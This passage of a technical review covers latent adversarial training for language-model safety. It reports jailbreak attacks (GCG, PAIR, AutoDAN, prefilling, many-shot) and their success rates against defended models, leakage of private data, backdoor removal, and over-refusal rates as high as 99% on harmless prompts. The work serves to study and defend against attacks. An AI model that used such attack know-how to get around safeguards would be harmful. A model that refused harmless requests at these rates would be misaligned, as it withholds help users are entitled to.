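The statements appeared to do less damage to general ability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 scored 75% originally, 74% with the personality statements and 46% with LAT. But the LAT baseline may not have been fair. Llama 2 with this baseline complied with only 13% of harmless requests and scored 0.24 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 96% compliance, on a different set of harmless requests, and an MT-Bench score of 0.59 for their own Llama 2 model. Different settings or prompts may explain the gap, but a comparison with a baseline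 this much worse than theirs is weak evidence about which competing task harms general ability more.

Le and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on six other collections of harmful requests, and the average rate of wrong responses fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. They take this as evidence that traits generalise better than specific harmful behaviours, but they compare the trained model here only with the original, not with LAT.

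Two months later, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) published a longer study of the same method, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. The two papers have four authors in common, and the number 66 appears in both, but their experiments differ. The later study's main model is Qwen3-8B, and its default training set contains only negative statements, such as "I insult people", which the model must learn to disagree with. Because the teams overlap, the study is best read as follow-up work rather than an independent replication.

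Merzouk and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on Qwen3-8B. On Llama 3, the statements did about as well as LAT against jailbreaks but worse on direct requests. They stopped LAT training when it began to damage general ability, which left the LAT model more vulnerable than in the original work. They also describe LAT as trained on HarmBench, which would give it an advantage on a HarmBench test. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that Mistral-7B wrote new requests for the original training, based on AdvBench examples, so that advantage may not exist.

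The later study's most informative experiments changed the statements or their answers. Merzouk and colleagues tried:

- swapping the answers, so that the model learned to endorse bad traits and reject good ones
- shuffling the answers at random
- using traits with no obvious bearing on safety, such as artistic interests and sociability
- using all 3,767 statements in the item pool

Each of these could eventually lower the success rate of direct requests, but only by severely damaging the model's general ability. When each variant had reached a success rate of 5% or less, the negative statements retained at least 19% more of the model's performance on a short version of MMLU than any alternative did.

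A fall in attack success does not show that the adversary's task was well chosen, because enough latent adversarial training on almost anything may stop a model from giving harmful answers, if only by making it worse at answering. A relevant task seems to reduce this damage. Le and colleagues found something different when they swapped the answers on Llama 3. The model became more vulnerable to most attacks, and TAP's success rate rose from 26% to 38%. The two studies used different models and statements and may have trained for different lengths of time, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but the effect of reversed traits remains unsettled.

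Another worry is that a model could do well in the negative-only version by learning to reject whatever it reads, because every training example has the same correct answer, "I do not agree with this statement". To check for this, Merzouk and colleagues tested the models on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, compared with 66% after training on personality statements and 99% after LAT. The personality-trained model was therefore more reluctant to answer, but not by nearly enough to explain its low attack success rates.

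The earlier results on the same benchmark are less reassuring. Le and colleagues report refusal rates of 97.3% for personality statements and 99.6% for LAT. They describe the difference as better calibration, but a model that refuses 97% of these prompts has hardly learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The high refusal rates for LAT may partly reflect its training data. The harmful requests are blunt and the benign examples are ordinary conversations, so the data probably includes few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

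Personality statements might also work only by strengthening refusals that earlier safety training had put in place. Merzouk and colleagues therefore tried Mistral-7B, which has had much less safety training and initially complied with 79% of direct harmful requests. After eight training steps, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3% and AutoDAN's from 81% to 1%, but direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time and PAIR 25%. The statements clearly had an effect on a model with weak refusals. The researchers had not tuned the settings for Mistral, and longer training might have done better.

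The competing task evidently does not have to refer to the harm it is meant to prevent. However, the best results came on models that already refused many harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues have not yet compared the internal directions for disagreeing with a bad trait and for refusing a harmful request, so the idea that personality and harm avoidance share structure is still a hypothesis.

### Leaking private data

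At the other extreme, the adversary can aim at particular words in a particular document. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes an attempt to have a language model answer questions about private documents without revealing sensitive details. For example, a doctor who isn't entitled to see a patient's records might ask whether the patient's symptoms fit a diagnosis. Secure hardware can hide the computation from whoever runs the server, but it cannot stop the model from putting private details in its answer.

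For a document x, a query q and a set s of sensitive items in the document, the adversary looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$-\log\bigl(1 - P(s \mid x, q, \delta)\bigr)$$

where P is the probability that the answer discloses any of those items. The expression rises with that probability, so this adversary is a targeted one. Training then changes the weights to lower the same quantity. The items are in the prompt, so the model has no knowledge to unlearn. It has to learn not to repeat certain things it has just read.

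Duddu and He used Microsoft Presidio, a tool that detects personal information, to find sensitive items such as people's names, places, dates and times, email addresses and phone numbers. For a task that involved answering questions about a passage, they trained the model on 100 documents and tested it on 100 others. Adversarial queries used AutoDAN and many-shot attacks, while indirect queries asked the model to describe the items or spell them out. The table gives the share of answers that repeated a sensitive item word for word, before and after latent adversarial training.

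| | Ordinary queries | Adversarial queries | Indirect queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 1% → 9% | 100% → 18% | 54% → 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% → 5% | 100% → 11% | 22% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% → 6% | 57% → 16% | 63% → 14% |

The test documents were new, so exact targets were enough to teach the models a general habit of withholding names and dates from people trying to extract that information, rather than just a list of forbidden words.

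The habit did not reliably carry over to indirect queries. Gemma's leakage on these queries rose from 22% to 33%, but this rise is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. On another task, where the model searched a collection of passages, Gemma's leakage on indirect queries rose from 61% to 89%, with a standard deviation of 7 points in each case. Duddu and He attribute such increases to an unintended interaction between adversarial robustness and indirect leakage, but do not identify the mechanism. Leakage on ordinary queries also rose slightly after training in the question-answering task.

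Duddu and He's full system combines the training with a second language model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals anything sensitive. With this filter, leakage was at most 5% for every model, task and type of query. The filter can catch paraphrases that an adversary targeting exact words does not cover.

Neither the training nor the filter protects an item that Presidio fails to flag, because the adversary never tries to elicit it and the filter does not look for it. The evaluation does not count it as a leak either. A rare diagnosis, for example, might identify a patient as surely as a name would, but it is not among the five categories. Duddu and He therefore describe their leakage rates as lower bounds, and say that measuring how far these fall below the true rates would require documents with sensitive items labelled by hand.

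## The training loop, step by step

For refusal training, each iteration of targeted LAT needs a batch of harmful requests x, each paired with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, and a batch of ordinary requests with helpful replies. The procedure of Sheshadri and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Run the harmful requests through the model and add a perturbation δ to the residual stream at each chosen layer. At first δ is zero or a small random vector.
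2. Compute the attack loss, which is low when the harmful answer is likely and the refusal is unlikely. Keep the weights fixed and find the gradient of this loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that lowers the attack loss.
4. If δ is now longer than the bound ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, such as 16.
6. Leave the final δ in place and compute the defence loss, which is low when the refusal is likely and the harmful answer is unlikely.
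7. Remove δ and compute the benign loss on the ordinary requests.
8. Add the two losses together and update the weights to lower the total.

Training then moves on to new requests and a new δ. The perturbations are applied only during training, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than the original. Each LAT training run took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100 GPU.

### Projected gradient descent

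Steps 2 to 5 are projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues used on images. A real δ has thousands of components for each token, but this example uses two. Suppose the bound is 2 and a gradient step has taken δ to (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the procedure multiplies it by 2/5. The result, (1.2, 1.6), has a length of 2 and points in the same direction. If the step had taken δ to (0.9, 1.2), the procedure would have left it unchanged, because its length of 1.5 is within the bound.

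The search can continue after δ reaches the bound. Suppose the gradient at (1.2, 1.6) is (1, −0.5) and the step size is 1. Subtracting the gradient gives (0.2, 2.1), which is slightly longer than the bound of 2, so the projection shrinks it to about (0.19, 1.99). The length of δ is still 2, but its new direction should lower the attack loss further. The adversary recomputes the gradient at every step because the gradient is only accurate close to the current δ.

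### The defence loss

For refusal training, the model's loss on the perturbed requests is the attack loss with the labels restored:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\bigr)$$

The toward term now favours the refusal, and the away term penalises the harmful answer. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.2 under the adversary's perturbation and the harmful answer has 0.5. The defence loss is then 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If the weight update changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1 under the same perturbation, the defence loss falls to 0.62 and the attack loss rises from 0.92 to 3.22.

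Sheshadri and colleagues' formula for the away term uses the probability of a whole answer. If taken literally, the term would have almost no effect on training. A harmful answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only about 0.00003, and the away term would also be about 0.00003. Computing the term for each token and adding the results gives about 230. The corresponding formula for unlearning does sum over tokens, and the refusal loss probably does the same in practice.

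### The benign loss

The defence loss covers only harmful requests, so a model could minimise it by refusing everything. The benign loss discourages this by training on ordinary requests with no perturbation present. Sheshadri and colleagues took these requests from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, and used two versions of the loss. One is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the reply y in the dataset:

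$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \text{KL}\bigl[P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Reducing the supervised loss can increase the KL loss. Suppose that at some point in a reply the original model gives one word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and that the dataset uses the second word. If training makes the two words equally likely, the supervised loss falls from 1.20 to 0.69, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.08. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write like the dataset, which makes the model worse if the dataset's replies are worse than its own. The KL loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour, whatever the quality of the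 dataset's replies.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the supervised loss for Llama 2 and the KL loss for Llama 3. They found that the KL version generally worked better and helped more capable models keep their abilities. Differences between their Llama 2 and Llama 3 results may therefore come partly from the different benign losses. The KL version takes some extra computation because the frozen copy must also process the ordinary requests.

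For backdoor removal, the benign loss is the DPO loss on pairs of helpful and unhelpful replies, again without a perturbation. In the unlearning experiments, the model trained on general text and instruction-following examples.

### Which positions and layers to perturb

In refusal training and backdoor removal, the adversary perturbs only the prompt's token positions. The adversary computes its loss with the harmful answer after the prompt, while the defender mostly computes its loss with the refusal in that place. A perturbation fitted to the fifth word of a harmful answer would make little sense at the fifth word of a refusal, and the two answers may differ in length. Perturbing the prompt still affects the answer, because in later layers each answer position can draw on the prompt positions before it. In unlearning, the adversary and the defender use the same passage, so the perturbation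 covers that passage.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one. After trying different choices, they settled on four layers spread roughly evenly through the network. In the jailbreak experiments these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32, and in the backdoor experiments layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Even spacing is a rule of thumb that saves a lot of searching, but it has not been shown to be optimal. With RMU, they got the best results from perturbing only the activations just before the layer that RMU targets.

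The adversary optimises the perturbations at the four layers together, because a change at layer 8 alters what reaches layer 16. Each layer has its own bound. If the layers shared one bound, the adversary could put the whole perturbation into whichever layer was easiest to exploit, and training might do little to protect the others. This is a plausible reason for separate bounds, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe a comparison with perturbing a single layer, which does not show whether a shared bound would be worse.

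The equations also don't make fully clear whether ε limits the perturbation at each token or over the whole prompt. With a bound of 6, the perturbation of a 100-token prompt could have a total length of 60 if the limit applies per token, but only 6 if it applies to the whole prompt.

### A published configuration

Assogba and colleagues listed the main settings of their February 2026 reimplementation:

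| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Where the adversary acts | Embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Bound on the perturbation | 6.0 |
| Adversary's steps per attack | 16 |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.001 |
| Trainable weights | LoRA adapters of rank 64 |
| Optimiser for the weights | AdamW, learning rate 0.00008 |
| Weight updates per attack | 4 |
| Length of training | 500 steps |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and memory than training all the weights. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-64 adapter has 524,288 numbers to train, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million or so in the full matrix. Assogba and colleagues attached adapters to the attention matrices and to the matrices of the MLP blocks, the part of each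 layer that processes every position separately.

The description omits the batch size and the benign loss, so anyone reproducing the training would have to choose them. It is also unclear whether the 500 steps are single weight updates or iterations of four updates each, which would make 2,000 updates. Making several updates per attack saves computation, but the later updates use a perturbation optimised for slightly older weights.

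The learning rate may matter as much as the bound. If δ starts at zero and takes 16 plain gradient steps at a rate of 0.001, the gradient needs an average length of at least 375 for δ to reach a bound of 6. With smaller gradients, δ would never reach the bound, so raising it would change nothing. An optimiser that rescales the gradient would behave differently. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) linked the two settings in their LAT baseline by giving every step a length of ε/5, so that five steps in one direction reach the bound.

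The same layer number can also fall at different relative depths in different models. Assogba and colleagues treated layer 14 as near the middle of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layer 20 as near the middle of the 9-billion-parameter version. Layer 24 is therefore close to the end of the smaller model but only a little past the middle of the larger one, so the adversary leaves most of the larger model's second half unperturbed.

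Their formula for the objective differs from that of Sheshadri and colleagues as well:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), c) - L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), r)$$

Here the adversary raises the same loss that the model is trained to lower. The method still counts as targeted because this loss includes the harmful answer. But the model can lower the loss without limit by making the harmful answer ever less likely, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' away term levels off. If the training code follows the formula literally, training will push much harder to suppress answers that are already very unlikely, which may harm the model's general abilities.

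### Where training breaks

Sheshadri and colleagues say LAT is hard to configure, and they searched for a suitable bound in every experiment. Poor configuration may explain weak LAT baselines in later papers, such as Le and colleagues' version of Llama 2.

Training can also fail numerically. A computer returns NaN ("not a number") for an undefined calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, and a single NaN in the weights can spoil every later result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that handling NaNs and mixing in ordinary fine-tuning were key to stable training. The away term is one possible source of NaNs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, a probability of 0.999 rounds to 1, which makes log(1 − P) infinite unless the code guards against it.

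They also tried to combine LAT with R2D2, which trains on jailbreak prompts found by GCG. The training was unstable, and they left the combination to future work.

An adversary can also be too strong for the training to work. RMU redirects the activations of a target layer by training the weights of that layer and the two before it. Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller perturbation bound when they perturbed the earliest of these three layers, because otherwise the model failed to unlearn. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector of length 6.5, so a perturbation that grew to a similar size by the time it reached the target layer could cancel much of that push.

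### Bounds that follow the shape of the activations

An ordinary bound limits perturbations equally in every direction of the residual stream, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 1 is only 0.1 standard deviations along the first but 10 along the second, far outside the normal range of activations.

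Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation, then divides by the standard deviation along each one. The adversary chooses a perturbation within the bound in this whitened space, and the procedure converts it back to the original activation space. In the example, a whitened perturbation of (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1), which is one standard deviation in each direction.

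Sheshadri and colleagues tried this when unlearning the Harry Potter books. They computed the principal components from the activations on the books and on the version with generic details. They hoped the adversary would then work with coherent features, so that it could change whether the model recognised a passage as Harry Potter without destroying the passage's meaning. In the same experiment, they switched to training rank-64 LoRA adapters.

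The table compares this experiment with the main one. The familiarity scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much knowledge of the books a model reveals when a prompt is in Spanish, uses a jailbreak, or includes a summary or an excerpt of the books. Lower scores mean better unlearning. The original model had an MMLU accuracy of 46.7% and familiarity scores between 0.46 and 0.71.

| | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
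|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, without LAT | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main experiment, with LAT | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| With adapters, without LAT | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| With adapters, whitened LAT | 44.0% | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the new setup unlearned less but lost less general ability. LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points in the main experiment and raised it by 0.8 points in this one. However, the two LAT models scored almost the same, 43.9% and 44.0%. The apparent improvement came from the model without LAT, which scored 2.4 points lower than in the main experiment.

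The adapters are the most likely cause of that drop. Whitening cannot explain it, because a model trained without LAT has no perturbation to whiten. The adapters may also explain why LAT did so much less to reduce familiarity. To find out what whitening does, someone would have to train with adapters and an ordinary bound, then compare the result with the whitened version. Casper and colleagues also saw no clear difference when they rescaled the bound for each neuron, so there is little evidence so far that the shape of the bound matters.

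### Making the loop cheaper

LAT takes far less computation than searching for jailbreak prompts, but each step of the attack still requires a forward and a backward pass through much of the model. He et al. estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. In July 2026 they proposed a version that reduces the computation needed for both the attack and the weight updates.

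For the weight updates, they use representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the whole model and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here h is the activation vector at one position, and R picks out a small number of directions, 64 in the main experiments. The correction replaces the part of h along those directions with the learned values Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this trains 0.0066% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

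He et al. apply the correction to the last 20 tokens of the input. Correcting only the last token left the model vulnerable, because attention can carry the effects of an attack from earlier tokens. On Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, widening the window from one token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%. Placing the correction in a late layer also worked badly. Rank also mattered a great deal. On Llama 3.1, GCG succeeded 94% of the time with rank 4 and 15% with rank 64.

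To save compute, He and colleagues run the attack on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, and then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They build the surrogate by removing a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks. They choose which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss.

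The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. On Pythia-1.4B, removing the lowest-scoring quarter cut the computation per training step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. Removing the lowest-scoring half raised it to 89%, presumably because perturbations found on such a damaged copy no longer worked on the full model.

All the experiments used classifiers with two possible labels. In the main experiments, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. An attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel a review it had labelled correctly. The table compares ordinary LAT, which trains every weight, with the version that needs less compute. Both attacks add ten tokens to the end of the review, and the random attack tries up to 500 sets of tokens.

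| | Computation saved | GCG, ordinary LAT | GCG, cheaper version | Random tokens, ordinary LAT | Random tokens, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 10% | 26% | 6% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% | 1% | 14% |

The average saving was 29.6%, but GCG's success rate at least doubled on every model. GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time against undefended models, so the version that made this saving still removed most of the vulnerability. Each rate comes from only 100 reviews, but most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

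The version that uses less compute did better than ordinary LAT on two other tasks, tested only on Pythia-1.4B. On spam detection, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against it, compared with 29% against ordinary LAT. On a password-matching task, the rates were 52% and 88%, so neither form of LAT worked well. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the attacker's added text is about as long as the prompt.

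Each step took 31.8% less time on Pythia-1.4B but only 12.7% less on Qwen2.5-3B, even though the estimated reduction in computation was largest on Qwen. Peak memory use fell more sharply, by 57% on Pythia and by 74% on Qwen (from 56 to 15 gigabytes), which could allow training on much cheaper hardware.

These experiments used an untargeted adversary, which only tried to make the correct label less likely. The lack of a target hardly matters with only two labels, but it would matter for a chat model. The case for correcting only the end of the input may also be weaker for a chat model, because it produces a new token at every position of its reply, whereas a classifier takes its prediction from the last token. He and colleagues expect the savings in computation to carry over to models that generate text, but leave open whether the robustness would.

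## Jailbreak resistance when added to refusal training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks by starting with refusal training, then adding embedding-space adversarial training (EAT), and finally adding LAT. They measured the robustness of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at each stage, so each defence's contribution can be estimated. EAT produced most of the improvement in the StrongREJECT scores. LAT made a larger difference under HarmBench's grader.

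### The other defences

Refusal training uses the same toward and away terms as LAT's defence loss, but without the perturbation. It teaches the model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but does not guarantee that the model will also refuse disguised ones.

R2D2 trains on disguised requests as well. At each step, Mazeika and colleagues took eight prompts from a pool, improved each with five rounds of GCG, and trained the model to answer them with a fixed refusal. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against the Llama 2 chat model. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

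EAT replaces the search over tokens with a gradient attack on the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The attack is targeted. It starts from the embeddings of a harmful request x and repeatedly changes the perturbation δ to make a harmful answer r more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta \log P(r \mid x + \delta^t)\bigr)$$

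The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, so every component of δ moves up or down by the same amount α. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps and capped each token's perturbation at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

A ten-step embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, whereas R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for each attack. On one A100, a single update of Mistral's weights took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's whole training run takes 299 times as much compute as theirs. That estimate assumes 2,000 iterations of R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500 steps, so the true ratio may be smaller, though it would still be large.

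Xhonneux and colleagues used a slightly different training loss from Sheshadri and colleagues. They tried the same away term, −log(1 − P), but could not find a model that was both robust and useful, so they minimised log P directly and added a cut-off to prevent over-optimisation. The two teams may have got different results with the term because they computed P differently. The term has almost no effect if P is the probability of a whole answer.

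Several experiments suggest that the gain in robustness depends on the attack used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma without the perturbations, it became no more robust. When they used one large attack step instead of ten small ones, it became about as robust as with ten, but its general ability suffered slightly more. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks also correlated with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99), although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points.

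The resulting models did well against attacks that work quite differently from perturbing embeddings. PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, succeeded on 4 of 40 requests (10%) against Zephyr-7B after this training and on 16 of 40 (40%) against the R2D2 model. PAIR still often succeeded against Mistral-7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, which is how the harmful requests in its training data were phrased. It refused a command to tell a story but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. Their own models showed some of the same tendency but refused far fewer harmless commands.

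### Why perturbing embeddings might help against text

An attacker who types a prompt cannot choose arbitrary embeddings, but training against perturbed embeddings can still help because the perturbations may include every change the attacker could cause. In the simplest case, the input is a vector, the model multiplies it by an embedding matrix W, and the attacker can change the input by at most ρ. The embedding then changes by at most σ_max ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. A training adversary with a bound of at least σ_max ρ can therefore produce every embedding change that this attacker can.

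*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, which has a single attention layer with no softmax and performs linear regression. Each prompt contains N example pairs and a new input. Each pair consists of an input x and an answer y, where y is a fixed linear function of x. The model has to infer this function from the examples and predict the answer for the new input.

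During training, the adversary can move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M inputs by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak suffix changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang show that the expected error under the worst such attack is at most

$$O\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

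where σ_1 to σ_d are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest. The bound rises with the number of inputs the attacker can change and with the size of each change. It falls as the training adversary's ε rises. If every singular value is 1, for example, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 divides the term by 17.

This explains how robustness to embedding attacks could carry over to input attacks, but it is far from a guarantee for chat models. The error may not fall when its upper bound does, and the O(1) term remains however large ε is. The singular values also come from the trained model, so the bound might not fall at all if training with a larger ε made them larger. Fu and Wang also analyse training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, rather than the loss itself, to get an exact solution.

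The comparison with real tokens is also loose. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, which is at least 14 times the largest perturbation Xhonneux and colleagues allowed. Replacing a word with an unrelated one would therefore usually move the embedding far outside the region covered in training, and a suffix adds tokens that the original request did not have. EAT's success against these attacks must depend on some kind of generalisation, which the theory describes only in a toy setting. The theorem also covers only perturbations of embeddings, not of later layers.

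Fu and Wang used the theorem to design an extra penalty that makes the singular values more equal. The results on six chat models were mixed. On Llama 2, the penalty lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of answer quality. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it considerably reduced answer quality without consistently improving robustness. They weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, so the penalty may not explain the differences. Changing the penalty's strength had surprisingly little effect, so these experiments only weakly support the theory.

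### Results on Llama 2

The table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results on the Llama 2 chat model, graded by StrongREJECT. All the trained versions include refusal training. The figures are means over three random seeds, with standard errors. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, and compute is the number of passes through the model relative to refusal training alone.

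| | Original model | Refusal training | With R2D2 | With EAT | With EAT and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.0% | 2.2 ± 1.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.2 ± 0.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2 ± 5.3% | 6.5 ± 0.3% | 3.0 ± 1.2% | 2.5 ± 0.6% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6 ± 3.9% | 7.3 ± 1.6% | 4.3 ± 2.1% | 2.9 ± 1.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1 ± 5.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.7 ± 0.1% | 0.6 ± 0.4% |
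| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0 ± 10.4% | 0.7 ± 0.3% | 1.9 ± 0.3% | 0.7 ± 0.4% |
| Many-shot | 20.8% | 10.2 ± 5.1% | 2.6 ± 0.9% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 46.4% | 45.6 ± 1.2% | 44.1 ± 0.1% | 44.8 ± 0.3% | 45.4 ± 0.1% |
| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.632 ± 0.045 | 0.569 ± 0.029 | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.586 ± 0.007 |
| Compliance | 97.6% | 93.6 ± 3.5% | 93.8 ± 2.1% | 94.4 ± 2.8% | 96.2 ± 1.6% |
| Compute | 0x | 1x | 6558x | 9x | 9x |

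Refusal training alone reduced the success of prefilling, PAIR and many-shot attacks, but GCG and AutoPrompt succeeded at least as often as before. The standard error of 10.4 points for GCG corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 points between seeds, so some runs must have produced models much more vulnerable to GCG than others. Both versions with continuous attacks gave far more consistent results.

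Sheshadri and colleagues emphasise that the full combination matched or beat R2D2 on every measure except AutoPrompt, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, at about 36 times fewer, because a GPU can evaluate many of GCG's candidate prompts in parallel.

LAT accounts for only part of this. EAT without LAT used the same amount of compute and also beat R2D2 against PAIR, prefilling and many-shot attacks, and on all three measures of ordinary performance. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it trains on, and against the closely related AutoPrompt. EAT and LAT both use much less compute than R2D2 because they take gradient steps, on the embeddings or on later activations, instead of searching over tokens.

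Adding LAT to EAT takes almost no extra compute by this measure. The backward pass that computes the gradient at the embeddings already goes through the later layers, so it can also supply the gradients for the latent perturbations. That probably explains why EAT's relative compute is 9x both with and without LAT.

### LAT's own contribution

Under StrongREJECT, EAT accounts for most of the gain over refusal training. The success rate of prefilling attacks falls from 10.6% with refusal training alone to 4.3% with EAT and 2.9% with both EAT and LAT. For PAIR, the rate falls from 12.2% to 3.0% and then to 2.5%. The reductions from adding LAT, 1.4 and 0.5 points, are smaller than the uncertainty in each difference. The evidence that LAT helps is stronger for GCG, where adding it lowers the rate from 1.9% to 0.7%, but grading errors could still matter at rates this low.

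Sheshadri and colleagues also graded the same attacks with HarmBench's more lenient grader:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With R2D2 | With EAT | With EAT and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.0% | 4.9 ± 2.7% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 1.0 ± 0.0% | 0.3 ± 0.3% |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 31.7 ± 2.4% | 18.0 ± 0.7% | 17.7 ± 0.8% | 5.0 ± 0.2% |
| Prefilling | 59.4% | 22.6 ± 9.6% | 21.5 ± 2.1% | 14.6 ± 9.5% | 12.2 ± 4.8% |
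| AutoPrompt | 22.9% | 28.5 ± 14.4% | 0.7 ± 0.3% | 2.1 ± 0.0% | 2.1 ± 0.4% |
| GCG | 41.7% | 49.0 ± 24.0% | 2.8 ± 0.7% | 8.0 ± 1.3% | 1.8 ± 0.7% |
| Many-shot | 94.9% | 45.8 ± 18.1% | 11.1 ± 0.3% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |

LAT now cuts PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. Both differences are several times their standard errors. LAT still brings no clear gain against prefilling and none against AutoPrompt, and EAT had already stopped the many-shot attacks.

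The disagreement over PAIR may have arisen because the EAT model often went along with the rewritten requests but gave vague or unconvincing answers. HarmBench's grader would count these as successes, while StrongREJECT would give them low scores. If so, LAT would have made the model less likely to attempt an answer. Alternatively, some of PAIR's rewrites may have drifted toward milder requests, and HarmBench's grader may have counted too many of the replies as successes. Choosing between these explanations would require reading the replies.

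The choice of grader should depend on the developer's concern. For a weak model, a vague answer to a dangerous question may do little harm, and the StrongREJECT results suggest that LAT adds little once EAT is in place. A more capable model that was equally willing to comply might give a useful answer, so the HarmBench results may be more relevant to it, but the experiment did not include such a model.

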